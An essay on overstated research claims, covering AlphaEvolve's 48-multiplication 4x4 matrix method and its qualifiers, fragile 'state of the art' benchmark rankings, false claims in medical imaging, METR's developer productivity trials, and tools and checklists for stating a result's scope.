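Proofs about sorting networks avoid this problem because the definition of a network fixes the permitted steps. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proves that a network needs at least 35 comparators (compare-and-swap steps) for 11 inputs and at least 39 for 12. The search for 11 inputs took just under five hours. Its author also produced certificates that let a separate program check the proof.

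*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports an AI agent's failed attempt to beat the record of 180 comparators for a 31-input sorting network, where the proven lower bound is only 141. The agent found that removing any single comparator breaks the record network, but it did not find a smaller one. The paper claims no improvement, does not call 179 impossible, and notes that every search started from the record network.

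The evidence on AlphaDev would support this:

> We trained AlphaDev to write assembly routines that sort three to five numbers. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 for our human benchmark. C++ versions of its routines made sorting in libc++ up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. In a later test on two processors, a simple C++ routine sorted three numbers faster than our assembly version. Shorter programs exist if loops or lookup tables are allowed.

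### Why one multiplication matters

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B uses eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the result C. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

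Adding and subtracting these products gives the entries of C. For example, c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct entry.

Strassen's method uses more additions than the schoolbook method, but it also works when each entry is itself a matrix. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method uses seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 in all, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. Multiplying large blocks takes far more computation than adding them, so saved multiplications matter more as matrices grow.

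If a method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with r multiplications, applying it recursively to blocks multiplies n × n matrices with n^(log₄ r) multiplications. The exponent is about 2.807 for r = 49 and 2.792 for r = 48. At 4 × 4, going from 49 to 48 is a 2% reduction. At 4,096 × 4,096, the recursion has six levels, and the reduction is 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12%.

### How AlphaEvolve found 48

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. For matrix multiplication, the team began with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods, and after 15 changes AlphaEvolve had a much better one.

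That program looks for 48 products, each a sum of entries of A times a sum of entries of B. A, B and C have 16 entries each, so the program must find 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 coefficients. These must satisfy 4,096 equations, which together ensure that the method gives the right answer for all matrices. The search gradually reduces the error in the equations. The test then rounds the coefficients to whole and half numbers and checks whether they solve the equations exactly. Some of the coefficients the search found were complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1.

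The AlphaEvolve paper's abstract describes "a procedure to multiply two 4 × 4 complex-valued matrices using 48 scalar multiplications" and calls it the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting". Across 54 matrix sizes, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists 14 improvements on the best known method and 38 ties, which leaves two sizes where AlphaEvolve fell short. The ties include 3 × 3 and 5 × 5.

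### Methods that use fewer than 48

Read literally, the claim describes a feat that was already possible in 1968. That year Shmuel Winograd published a trick for numbers that commute, meaning that xy = yx, as all complex numbers do. He rewrote a sum of two products as

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

This uses three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ involves only a row of A and b₁b₂ only a column of B, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, the mixed products take 32 multiplications, two for each of the 16 entries. The row terms and column terms take eight each, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970 for number systems that allow division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later reached 46 without division.

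These methods fail on blocks. Multiplying out the first pair of brackets gives b₂a₂, but the correct answer contains a₂b₂, and the two are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. A program can therefore use Winograd's trick once, on the individual numbers at the end of a calculation, but can't repeat it to lower the exponent. Strassen's method works on blocks because it always keeps entries of A to the left of entries of B.

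Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but don't work recursively on larger matrices. Their abstract makes this distinction only with the words "in this setting". Specialists would use the term "non-commutative", which describes a method that doesn't rely on xy = yx.

### Removing the complex numbers

Complex coefficients make a method less useful for matrices of real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, which more than cancels the reduction from 49 multiplications to 48.

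A month after the announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. They used the identity

AB = U · [(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW)] · W⁻¹

where U, V and W are fixed matrices with inverses. Applying AlphaEvolve's method to the two bracketed matrices gives another method with 48 multiplications, because the fixed matrices only change the coefficients of the sums. The team found U, V and W that made every coefficient a fraction.

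The new method still divides by 2, so it works only in rings (number systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication) that contain an inverse of 2. The abstract first gives a broader scope, "any ring except those of characteristic 2" (those where 1 + 1 = 0), and then the correct one. The two scopes differ for arithmetic modulo 4, for instance, where 1 + 1 isn't 0 but no number times 2 gives 1. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of this kind can turn AlphaEvolve's method into one with only whole-number coefficients.

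The record for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices depends on the number system. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) put it at 48 multiplications for rings containing an inverse of 2 and 47 in characteristic 2. The 47 comes from AlphaTensor (Google DeepMind, 2022). Strassen's 49 works in any ring. None of these counts is a proven minimum for all methods, and mathematicians don't know the minimum even for 3 × 3 matrices.

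### When 48 multiplications save work

Multiplying a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers takes more operations with the new method than with Strassen's method or the schoolbook method. Dumas and colleagues' latest version uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, 252 in total. A version of Strassen's method tuned for 4 × 4 matrices uses 205 operations, and the schoolbook method uses 112.

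For large n × n matrices, the new method needs roughly a constant times n^2.792 total operations, and Strassen's needs another constant times n^2.807. The new method's constant is larger, so it needs fewer operations only above a certain size. The last column below follows from the constants that Dumas and colleagues give. "Converted inputs" means that a program first rewrites the matrices in a form that needs fewer additions.

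| Version | Constant, 48 multiplications | Constant, 49 multiplications | Fewer operations with 48 above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 7.38 | 5.73 | n = 24 million |
| Converted inputs | 5.67 | 5 | n = 4,500 |

These sizes are rough because they leave out the time to move data through memory and smaller terms, including the one for the conversion. Researchers have greatly reduced the constant in about a year, from 10.84 in the first fractional version.

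Rounding errors matter in practice too. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) call their variant the most accurate known method faster than the schoolbook's n³, and they specify how they measure the magnitude of the input. When the measure is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, their error bound grows as n^2.335 and Strassen's as n^2.772. When it is the largest entry, Strassen's bound grows slightly more slowly than theirs, as n^3.585 compared with n^3.605.

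### The words that carry the claim

| Word removed | What a reader could then conclude | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "4 × 4" | AlphaEvolve found the best method for matrices in general | No. It only tied at 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, and methods for enormous matrices have an exponent below 2.372 |
| "complex-valued" | 48 multiplications are enough in any number system | Not shown in May 2025. Now proved wherever division by 2 is possible |
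| "non-commutative" | Nobody could multiply 4 × 4 matrices of numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications | No. Winograd's trick gives 48 and Waksman's method 46 |
| "multiplications" | The method needs fewer operations | No for a single 4 × 4 product of numbers |

The exponent in the first row is a separate record. Moran and colleagues put it at 2.371339 in February 2026, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) has since lowered it, with the result checked in exact arithmetic. The methods behind the record are practical only for astronomically large matrices.

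Some retellings dropped the qualifiers. R&D World wrote that Strassen's count of 49 multiplications "had never been beaten for general matrices". On a forum for the Julia programming language, a participant in the thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* proposed adding "(complex-valued)" to the thread's title.

### Correct but apparently not first

Anyone can prove that the 48 products work by having a computer substitute the coefficients into the 4,096 equations and confirm that all of them hold. A claim that a method is the first of its kind depends on a search of the literature rather than a calculation, and one overlooked paper can refute it.

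Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was "the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm" for complex 4 × 4 matrices, where rank means the number of multiplications, appears to be wrong. Igor Kaporin had published one in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced. Dumas and colleagues mention it in a footnote as a similar earlier result. Moran and colleagues credit Kaporin with a complex 48-multiplication method and analyse its coefficients, which is good evidence that it exists and works. According to its title, Kaporin's paper used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique.

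AlphaEvolve's method is still new, because it can't be a version of Kaporin's. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of U, V and W can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's method, whereas Dumas and colleagues used such a change to remove them from AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve's method also turned out to be more useful.

The priority claim was repeated even after evidence against it had appeared. Two months after Moran and colleagues' paper, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* still called AlphaEvolve's method the first with 48 multiplications over the complex numbers. It added "and also the real field", but the real-field result was Dumas and colleagues' contribution.

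A version of the claim that keeps the result apart from its history would be:

AlphaEvolve found a non-commutative method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex coefficients. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. This comparison covers only multiplications, not additions or running time. Exact calculation confirms that AlphaEvolve's method is correct, and the method also works on matrices of blocks. Methods that require the entries to commute need only 46 multiplications but do not work on blocks. Kaporin published a different non-commutative method with 48 multiplications and complex coefficients in November 2024.

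## Calling a model "state of the art" on the strength of an average score

Calling a model "state of the art" is a claim about everything published so far, but researchers often support it only with the highest average score in a table. A single earlier paper can refute such a claim, as Kaporin's refuted the claim that AlphaEvolve was first to multiply complex 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

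For *Position*, the paper on "state of the art" claims mentioned in the first section, YongKyung Oh searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six large AI conferences for the phrase. In 2025, 5,974 of 20,610 abstracts (29%) used it. The share ranged from 20% at ACL, a language-processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The overall share was higher in 2021, at 33%, but the number of abstracts using the phrase has since doubled. Because the search only matched wording, it included abstracts that merely compare a model with "state-of-the-art methods" and missed those that claim "the best performance".

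### From task scores to a rank

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models, has 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A leaderboard, which is a public ranking of models, can calculate each model's accuracy in every subject, average the 57 figures and sort the models by the result. With k tasks and scores s for which higher is better, model A ranks above model B if

(1/k) · Σᵢ s(A, i) > (1/k) · Σᵢ s(B, i)

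According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), many well-known collections of tasks rank models by average score by default. Critics object that one unusual task can dominate the average, and that a point gained on one task may not be comparable to a point gained on another. Some leaderboards instead rate models by how often they beat each other.

Oh lists four things that readers may infer from "state of the art": the model has a better average, its lead is meaningfully large, it wins on most tasks, and it would stay in first place if the benchmark changed slightly. The average shows only the first. However, Oh did not ask any readers, and the paper's two versions describe the phrase's implications differently. The abstract on the conference website says that it "implies robust superiority", while the full paper mentions only "implicit assumptions". A specialist may take the phrase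 to mean just the best published number.

### Three checks on a lead

Oh turned the other three inferences into checks. Let A be the model with the better average, and let δᵢ be its lead over B on task i, which is negative where A loses.

- Effect size = (average of δᵢ) / (standard deviation of δᵢ). A fails at 0.2 or less.
- Win rate = (number of tasks with δᵢ > 0) / k. A fails at 0.6 or less.
- Breakdown point = (smallest number of tasks whose removal wipes out A's average lead) / k. A fails at 0.2 or less.

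To find the breakdown point, a program removes A's best tasks one at a time until the lead is gone. In this invented example, models A and C each compete with B on five tasks:

| | A against B | C against B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on each task | +10, −1, −1, −1, −1 | +0.6, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.4 |
| Average lead | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 | 0.07 |
| Effect size | 0.24 | 7.1 |
| Win rate | 20% | 100% |
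| Breakdown point | 0.2 | 1 |

A tops the leaderboard but scores lower than B on four of the five tasks. Removing the first task turns A's 1.2-point lead into a 1-point deficit, so the breakdown point is 0.2 (one task in five). That value fails under Oh's formula but passes under the paper's appendix, which fails only values below 0.2. Under the appendix's rule, no five-task comparison could fail, because 0.2 is the lowest possible value. A fails the win-rate check regardless of which rule is used.

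A narrowly passes the check on effect size, but effect size depends on how much a lead varies between tasks as well as on how large it is. C's lead is only half a point, perhaps too small for any user to notice, but its effect size is very large because the lead hardly varies. The paper describes an effect size of 0.2 as a gap slightly larger than the variation between tasks, when the gap is one-fifth of that variation. The check can also fail to catch a lead that comes from a single task. If A and B tie on every task but one, the effect size is 1/√k, which is above 0.2 whenever there are fewer than 25 tasks.

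Researchers who care whether a difference is large enough to matter in practice can set a minimum margin for calling one model better. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives the example of treating two models as equivalent unless their accuracies differ by more than two percentage points.

### Failure rates on ten leaderboards

Oh applied the checks to ten sets of public results from seven sources, with data up to the end of 2025. Each set included the 20 models with the best averages, or 14 for the two time-series sets. Oh compared every pair of models in each set and called a pair fragile if the model with the better average failed at least one check. The table gives the percentage of fragile pairs.

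| Benchmark | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
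| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Of all 1,702 pairs, 52% were fragile. The two TSFM-Bench rows, on time-series forecasting, use the same models and datasets. The squared-error row probably has the higher rate because squaring the errors lets one badly predicted dataset dominate the average. The 72 tasks also amount to fewer than 72 independent tasks, because they come from 18 datasets, each with several forecast lengths.

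TabArena's leaderboard, for data in tables, ranks models by Elo ratings, which come from wins and losses. Oh averaged raw errors instead, so the three TabArena rows don't reflect that ranking. In regression, where models predict a number, averaging raw errors gives more weight to datasets with large numbers. The effect sizes in the regression row average 0.28 and hardly vary. If a model's lead came entirely from one of the 13 datasets, the effect size would be 1/√13, or 0.28, so one dataset probably supplied nearly all of the difference in most pairs.

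### How much the checks' design matters

The thresholds are conventions. The 0.2 threshold for a small effect comes from a handbook for the behavioural sciences. Oh calls the win-rate threshold of 0.6 lenient because *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends 0.75 for a claim of superiority. But the two thresholds are not comparable. The win rate is a share of tasks, while the 0.75 refers to the probability that A scores higher when researchers repeat the experiment with different data splits and starting weights.

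With the win-rate threshold lowered to 0.5, a bare majority, the share of fragile pairs ranges from 35% to 75% and is below half in five of the ten sets. This contradicts Oh's statement in the main text that the rates are above 50% for all ten sets even at the most lenient single threshold, but it supports the broader point that the result doesn't depend on one cutoff.

A pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of three checks. This inflates the rates only modestly, because mostly the same pairs fail each check. On HELM MMLU, the breakdown point alone catches 35% of pairs, and adding the other two checks brings the total to 39%. The largest such increase is 14 points, for speech recognition.

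The choice of pairs matters more, because a "state of the art" claim is about first place, while the rates also cover comparisons such as second against nineteenth. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. Oh gives no separate rate for first against second, but it would probably be higher than the rates in the table, since models near the top have similar scores. The first two on HELM MMLU differed by only 0.07 percentage points.

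Oh argues that more tasks would not solve the problem either, because the share of fragile pairs on HELM MMLU was 30% with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. This result partly follows from how the checks are defined. Effect size and win rate describe how much the models' relative performance varies from task to task. Adding tasks makes the average more certain and measures this variation more precisely, but does not reduce the variation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculated a range for a model's rank on a new task, and in their simulations this range stayed the same width as the number of tasks grew.

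### When an average is enough

An engineer with a deadline may only want the model that does best overall. In the invented example, A is the right choice for anyone who divides their work equally among the five tasks and values a point equally on each. A remains better on average as long as the first task makes up more than one-eleventh of the work.

Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, but doesn't accept that they justify a claim of superiority. Someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its average MMLU score may get a model that is weak in chemistry. Oh replies that if users need only average performance, authors should say so. This is a good answer because the engineer's case for using the average doesn't depend on calling the winner "state of the art".

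### Luck in the test questions

Each task score comes from a limited number of questions, but the three checks treat it as exact, so a model can pass all three by luck. In the speech-recognition set, 103 of the 190 pairs passed, but only 17 differed significantly under a standard test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test). Eight tasks are too few to rule out chance in most cases.

Choosing the top score makes the problem worse. If ten equally good models take the same test, one will probably come first because the questions happened to suit it, and its score will be higher than its true ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. Their method works like this:

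1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank the models on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because scores from a larger test vary less.

In a snapshot from February 2026, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to that score, about four or five tasks. The test could not clearly separate the leaders from 11 other entries. To check the method, the team picked a winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, correcting for luck reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

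The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim the state of the art only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the seven records weren't necessarily luck. Each previous record-holder had also come first in a noisy ranking, so its score was probably too high as well, and part of the inflation cancels out when the two scores are compared. The estimate also applies to the 2026 field, not to the smaller fields in which the models set those records.

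Leaderboards that rank models by votes can be just as fragile. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the person had preferred a much less prominent model to the version that moved into first place.

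How much uncertainty to report depends on the scope of the claim. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating each model's 570,000 answers as separate observations supports a claim about these particular questions, and in that analysis the models were clearly distinguishable. A claim about new subjects requires treating the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects. The average scores were the same in this second analysis, but the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

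### Claimed wins in medical imaging

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 papers from a leading 2017 conference and found that 32% gave confidence intervals and 3% formally compared the methods. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and found that some popular language test sets were too small to detect typical improvements reliably.

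In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each claimed improvement was to be false. They read 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classification (such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease) and 221 were about segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. The typical lead over the second-best method was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

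The team defined the probability of a false claim as

P(true score of A ≤ true score of B, given the reported results)

where A is the method with the best reported score and B the runner-up. For classification, the calculation depends on the images that only one method gets right. Suppose, in an invented case, that A is right on 75% of 500 test images, B on 74%, and both on 67%. A alone is then right on 40 images and B alone on 35. Let q be the probability that, when exactly one method is right, it is A. If every possible result is equally likely before the test, q follows a Beta(41, 36) distribution, and the probability that q is at most one-half is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, it would be about 5%.

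Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers reported enough for this calculation. Their results were as follows:

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test images, all papers with a test set | 500 | 62 |
| Claims with more than a 5% chance of being false | 86% | 53% |
| Claims with more than a 30% chance of being false | 58% | 25% |

Segmentation does better despite its smaller test sets because each image provides much more information, as the method has to label every pixel.

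The 86% includes claims that are probably true, such as one with a 6% chance of being false, so it is not the share of false claims. Because A scored higher, the chance that a claim is false can't exceed 50%. With that limit, the figures in the table give an expected share of false claims between about 19% and 38% for classification, and between 9% and 23% for segmentation. By this calculation, most of the winning methods were better than the runner-up, but readers could not tell which ones.

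The estimates also depend on how often both methods are right on the same image, which the papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues took a typical value of 67% from their own tests of five networks on 12 other tasks. For segmentation, they used the typical correlation between methods' scores in an earlier competition. Their overall conclusion held when they tried lower and higher values, but the estimate for any single paper could be quite inaccurate. The calculation accounts only for luck in the choice of test images, not for weak baselines or test data that leaked into training, so the real share of false claims may be higher. Researchers who have their own results for each image don't have to guess the overlap and can upload them to DKFZ's *Claims Reloaded*, a free tool based on the study.

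### What to write instead

Oh recommends reporting win rates and effect sizes even alongside a modest phrase such as "ranks first on this benchmark", because readers may still read it as a broad claim. Each wording below requires a different kind of evidence.

| Wording | What the author has to show |
|---|---|
| "Had the highest average score on this leaderboard on 27 February 2026" | The scores, the entries compared and the date |
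| "Led the runner-up by 1.2 points on average but scored higher on only one of five tasks" | Both models' scores on every task |
| "Was in the leading group of 13 entries, which this test could not clearly separate" | How much the ranks change with a different sample of questions |
| "Scored higher than the runner-up on questions of this kind, by 1 to 3 points (95% interval)" | A comparison on the same questions, and a reason to think they are typical of their kind |
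| "Would probably score higher on average across new subjects" | A comparison that treats the subjects as a sample, and a description of the subjects it represents |
| "Is the state of the art" | A comparison with the best methods available at a stated date, on tasks that represent the field |

Some papers already use the third kind of wording. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests how well models identify the meaning of a word in a sentence, describes the leading models as "a band of statistically indistinguishable systems". It also records the model version and date of each test.

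The last wording requires evidence that a leaderboard alone can't provide. Nobody may have entered the best method, or someone may have entered it with poor settings. A large lead over the other entries wouldn't reveal either problem.

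## Getting scope into papers without burying the claim

Researchers can also state the limits of a result before anybody disputes it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, did so in 2025 after testing whether AI tools speed up programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the change in working time:

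change = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning a cut of 38%.

A headline such as "AI makes programmers slower" would be a superiority claim for working without AI, and as broad as most claims made for new models. Becker and colleagues listed several conclusions that their evidence did not support:

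| Unsupported conclusion | Why the trial does not support it |
|---|---|
| AI tools don't help in most software work | The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Both seem to have contributed to the slowdown, and neither applies to a small new project. |
| Future models won't speed up these developers on these projects | The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, and models were improving quickly. |
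| The 2025 models could not have done better | Better prompts, more computation per task or training on the project's own code might have produced a speedup. |

Some data support the first row, since developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They called this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

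### What METR's later data changed

METR later tested what the second row describes, in an experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

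METR considers even these figures unreliable because of who took part and what they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

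The 2025 result was about older tools, so the later data don't overturn it. But they make it misleading to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI tools in general, a caution already included in the original list. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes posts that made the opposite mistake by announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts presented an uncertain estimate for ten developers as a general finding.

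METR has since added a survey to its evidence, although METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its own trial, for example, developers misjudged their speed by 39 percentage points.

### Constraints on generality

Psychologists have proposed making such statements routine. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, observed that few papers identify the population their findings are meant to cover, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one. They proposed that every primary research article use its discussion section to state the constraints on its findings and give reasons for them.

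For the invented bug finder in the first section, the statement could be:

> We expect the model to detect more faults than version 4.1 of the tool in other open-source C functions of at most 50 lines, because we sampled from many such projects. We do not expect it to be more accurate where fewer than about 43% of functions are faulty, because it raises more false alarms. We have no evidence about longer functions or other languages.

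A constraints statement also limits how its authors can defend their claim because, according to FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, an open-science glossary entry, conditions they don't list are assumed not to matter. The bug-finder statement doesn't mention the processor, so if the model's lead disappeared on a different one, the authors couldn't dismiss that result as an unfair test. A good constraints statement therefore shows other researchers how to refute the claim, unlike an ungrounded qualification, which makes the claim harder to fault.

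*Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) extends the argument to repeat experiments. After a repeat fails, the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether some difference in procedure mattered, as Google and its critics did over the chip-layout tests. If the 2021 paper had said how much pre-training and computation the result depended on, both sides would have known in advance whether the San Diego team's first tests would count as a repeat.

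No study seems to have examined whether constraints statements change what authors claim elsewhere in a paper. The nearest evidence is *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a review of 533 articles in four leading journals. The shares of generalized claims for the *BMJ* and *NEJM* below follow from the review's totals and its comparison of *NEJM* with *The Lancet*.

| Journal | Reported limits on generalizing | Made at least one generalized claim |
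|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 55% | 84% |
| *BMJ* | 69% | 76% |
| *NEJM* | 63% | 46% |
| *JAMA* | 69% | 19% |

Articles in the *BMJ* and *JAMA* reported limits equally often, but *BMJ* articles were four times as likely to contain a generalized claim. The American Medical Association, which owns *JAMA*, tells researchers in its author guidelines to limit conclusions to the population their sample represents. Editors may prevent more generalized claims by enforcing a rule about conclusions than by requiring a paragraph on limitations. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and the journals publish different kinds of studies, which could also explain the difference.

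### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist introduced in 2021. Its first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. NeurIPS explains that claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize."

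This question covers the right part of the paper, because overstatement does most harm in the abstract. But authors have to judge their own wording, and an author who believes a model "outperforms existing tools" will answer yes. The question doesn't require them to state the comparator, the input conditions or the resource budget. Answering no also carries little penalty. NeurIPS (2026) says in its reviewing guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This encourages honesty, but it also means the checklist can't enforce much.

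NeurIPS (2026) limits papers to nine pages of content and abstracts to one paragraph, but the checklist doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors therefore have to cut other material to explain their scope in the abstract, but not in the checklist, where few readers will look.

The share of AI conference abstracts that use the phrase "state of the art" has fallen slightly since 2021, but this is very weak evidence that the checklist helped, because the count covers other conferences and doesn't show whether the claims were justified.

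### Scoring overstatement by machine

A checklist leaves reviewers to compare each claim with the evidence by hand. *RIGOURATE*, from January 2026, describes a system meant to help them. Its developers collected 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and used eight language models to produce the labels:

1. The models picked out sentences in the abstract and introduction that state the authors' own contributions. A majority vote settled disagreements and left 10,641 claims.
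2. They searched the rest of each paper for text, tables and figures that support each claim.
3. Each model scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review as extra context.
4. For the claims used in testing, the developers averaged all these scores.

The reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, mostly for claims that had looked well stated at first. The developers then trained smaller models to predict the scores, and the best one was off by 0.15 on average.

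Two people with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is encouraging, but such a small check is limited evidence for the accuracy of more than 10,000 labels. The developers also report that removing any one model changed the scores very little, so no single model dominated, but all eight could share the same mistake. The sample is also unusual because it includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score.

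*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* gives a more direct reason for caution. In that study, a language model judged claims against a summary of each paper's evidence, and two PhD students checked 40 of its labels. Both agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels they saw, but neither agreed with any of the 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" ones. The study used a single model with less evidence than RIGOURATE's panel had, so the result doesn't carry over directly to that panel. It does show that a judge can be mostly right about supported claims and still be useless for finding overstated ones.

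Even with perfect labels, RIGOURATE would miss most of the problems in the earlier cases, because it compares a claim only with the evidence in the same paper. A claim of a thousandfold speedup over a badly chosen solver would match that evidence exactly. The developers say that a high score should prompt a person to look more closely and should not be a reason for rejection.

The scale also doesn't penalize saying too little. In one demonstration, the developers wrote several versions of a finding about how a language model's internal representations of sentences change during training. A version with "formally prove" scored 0.85, and one that called the change "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. The low score is fair, but a vaguer sentence could have scored just as low. An author who revised a paper only to lower its scores would have no reason to stop adding caveats.

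### What language models do when asked to prepare a paper for review

Some language models already add caveats of this kind. The October 2026 study *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* had twelve models, eight of them successive GPT versions, revise each of 77 paragraphs so that it would "hold up under peer review". The paragraphs came from 20 computer-science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release. Each model received only the paragraph and a note on its place in the paper.

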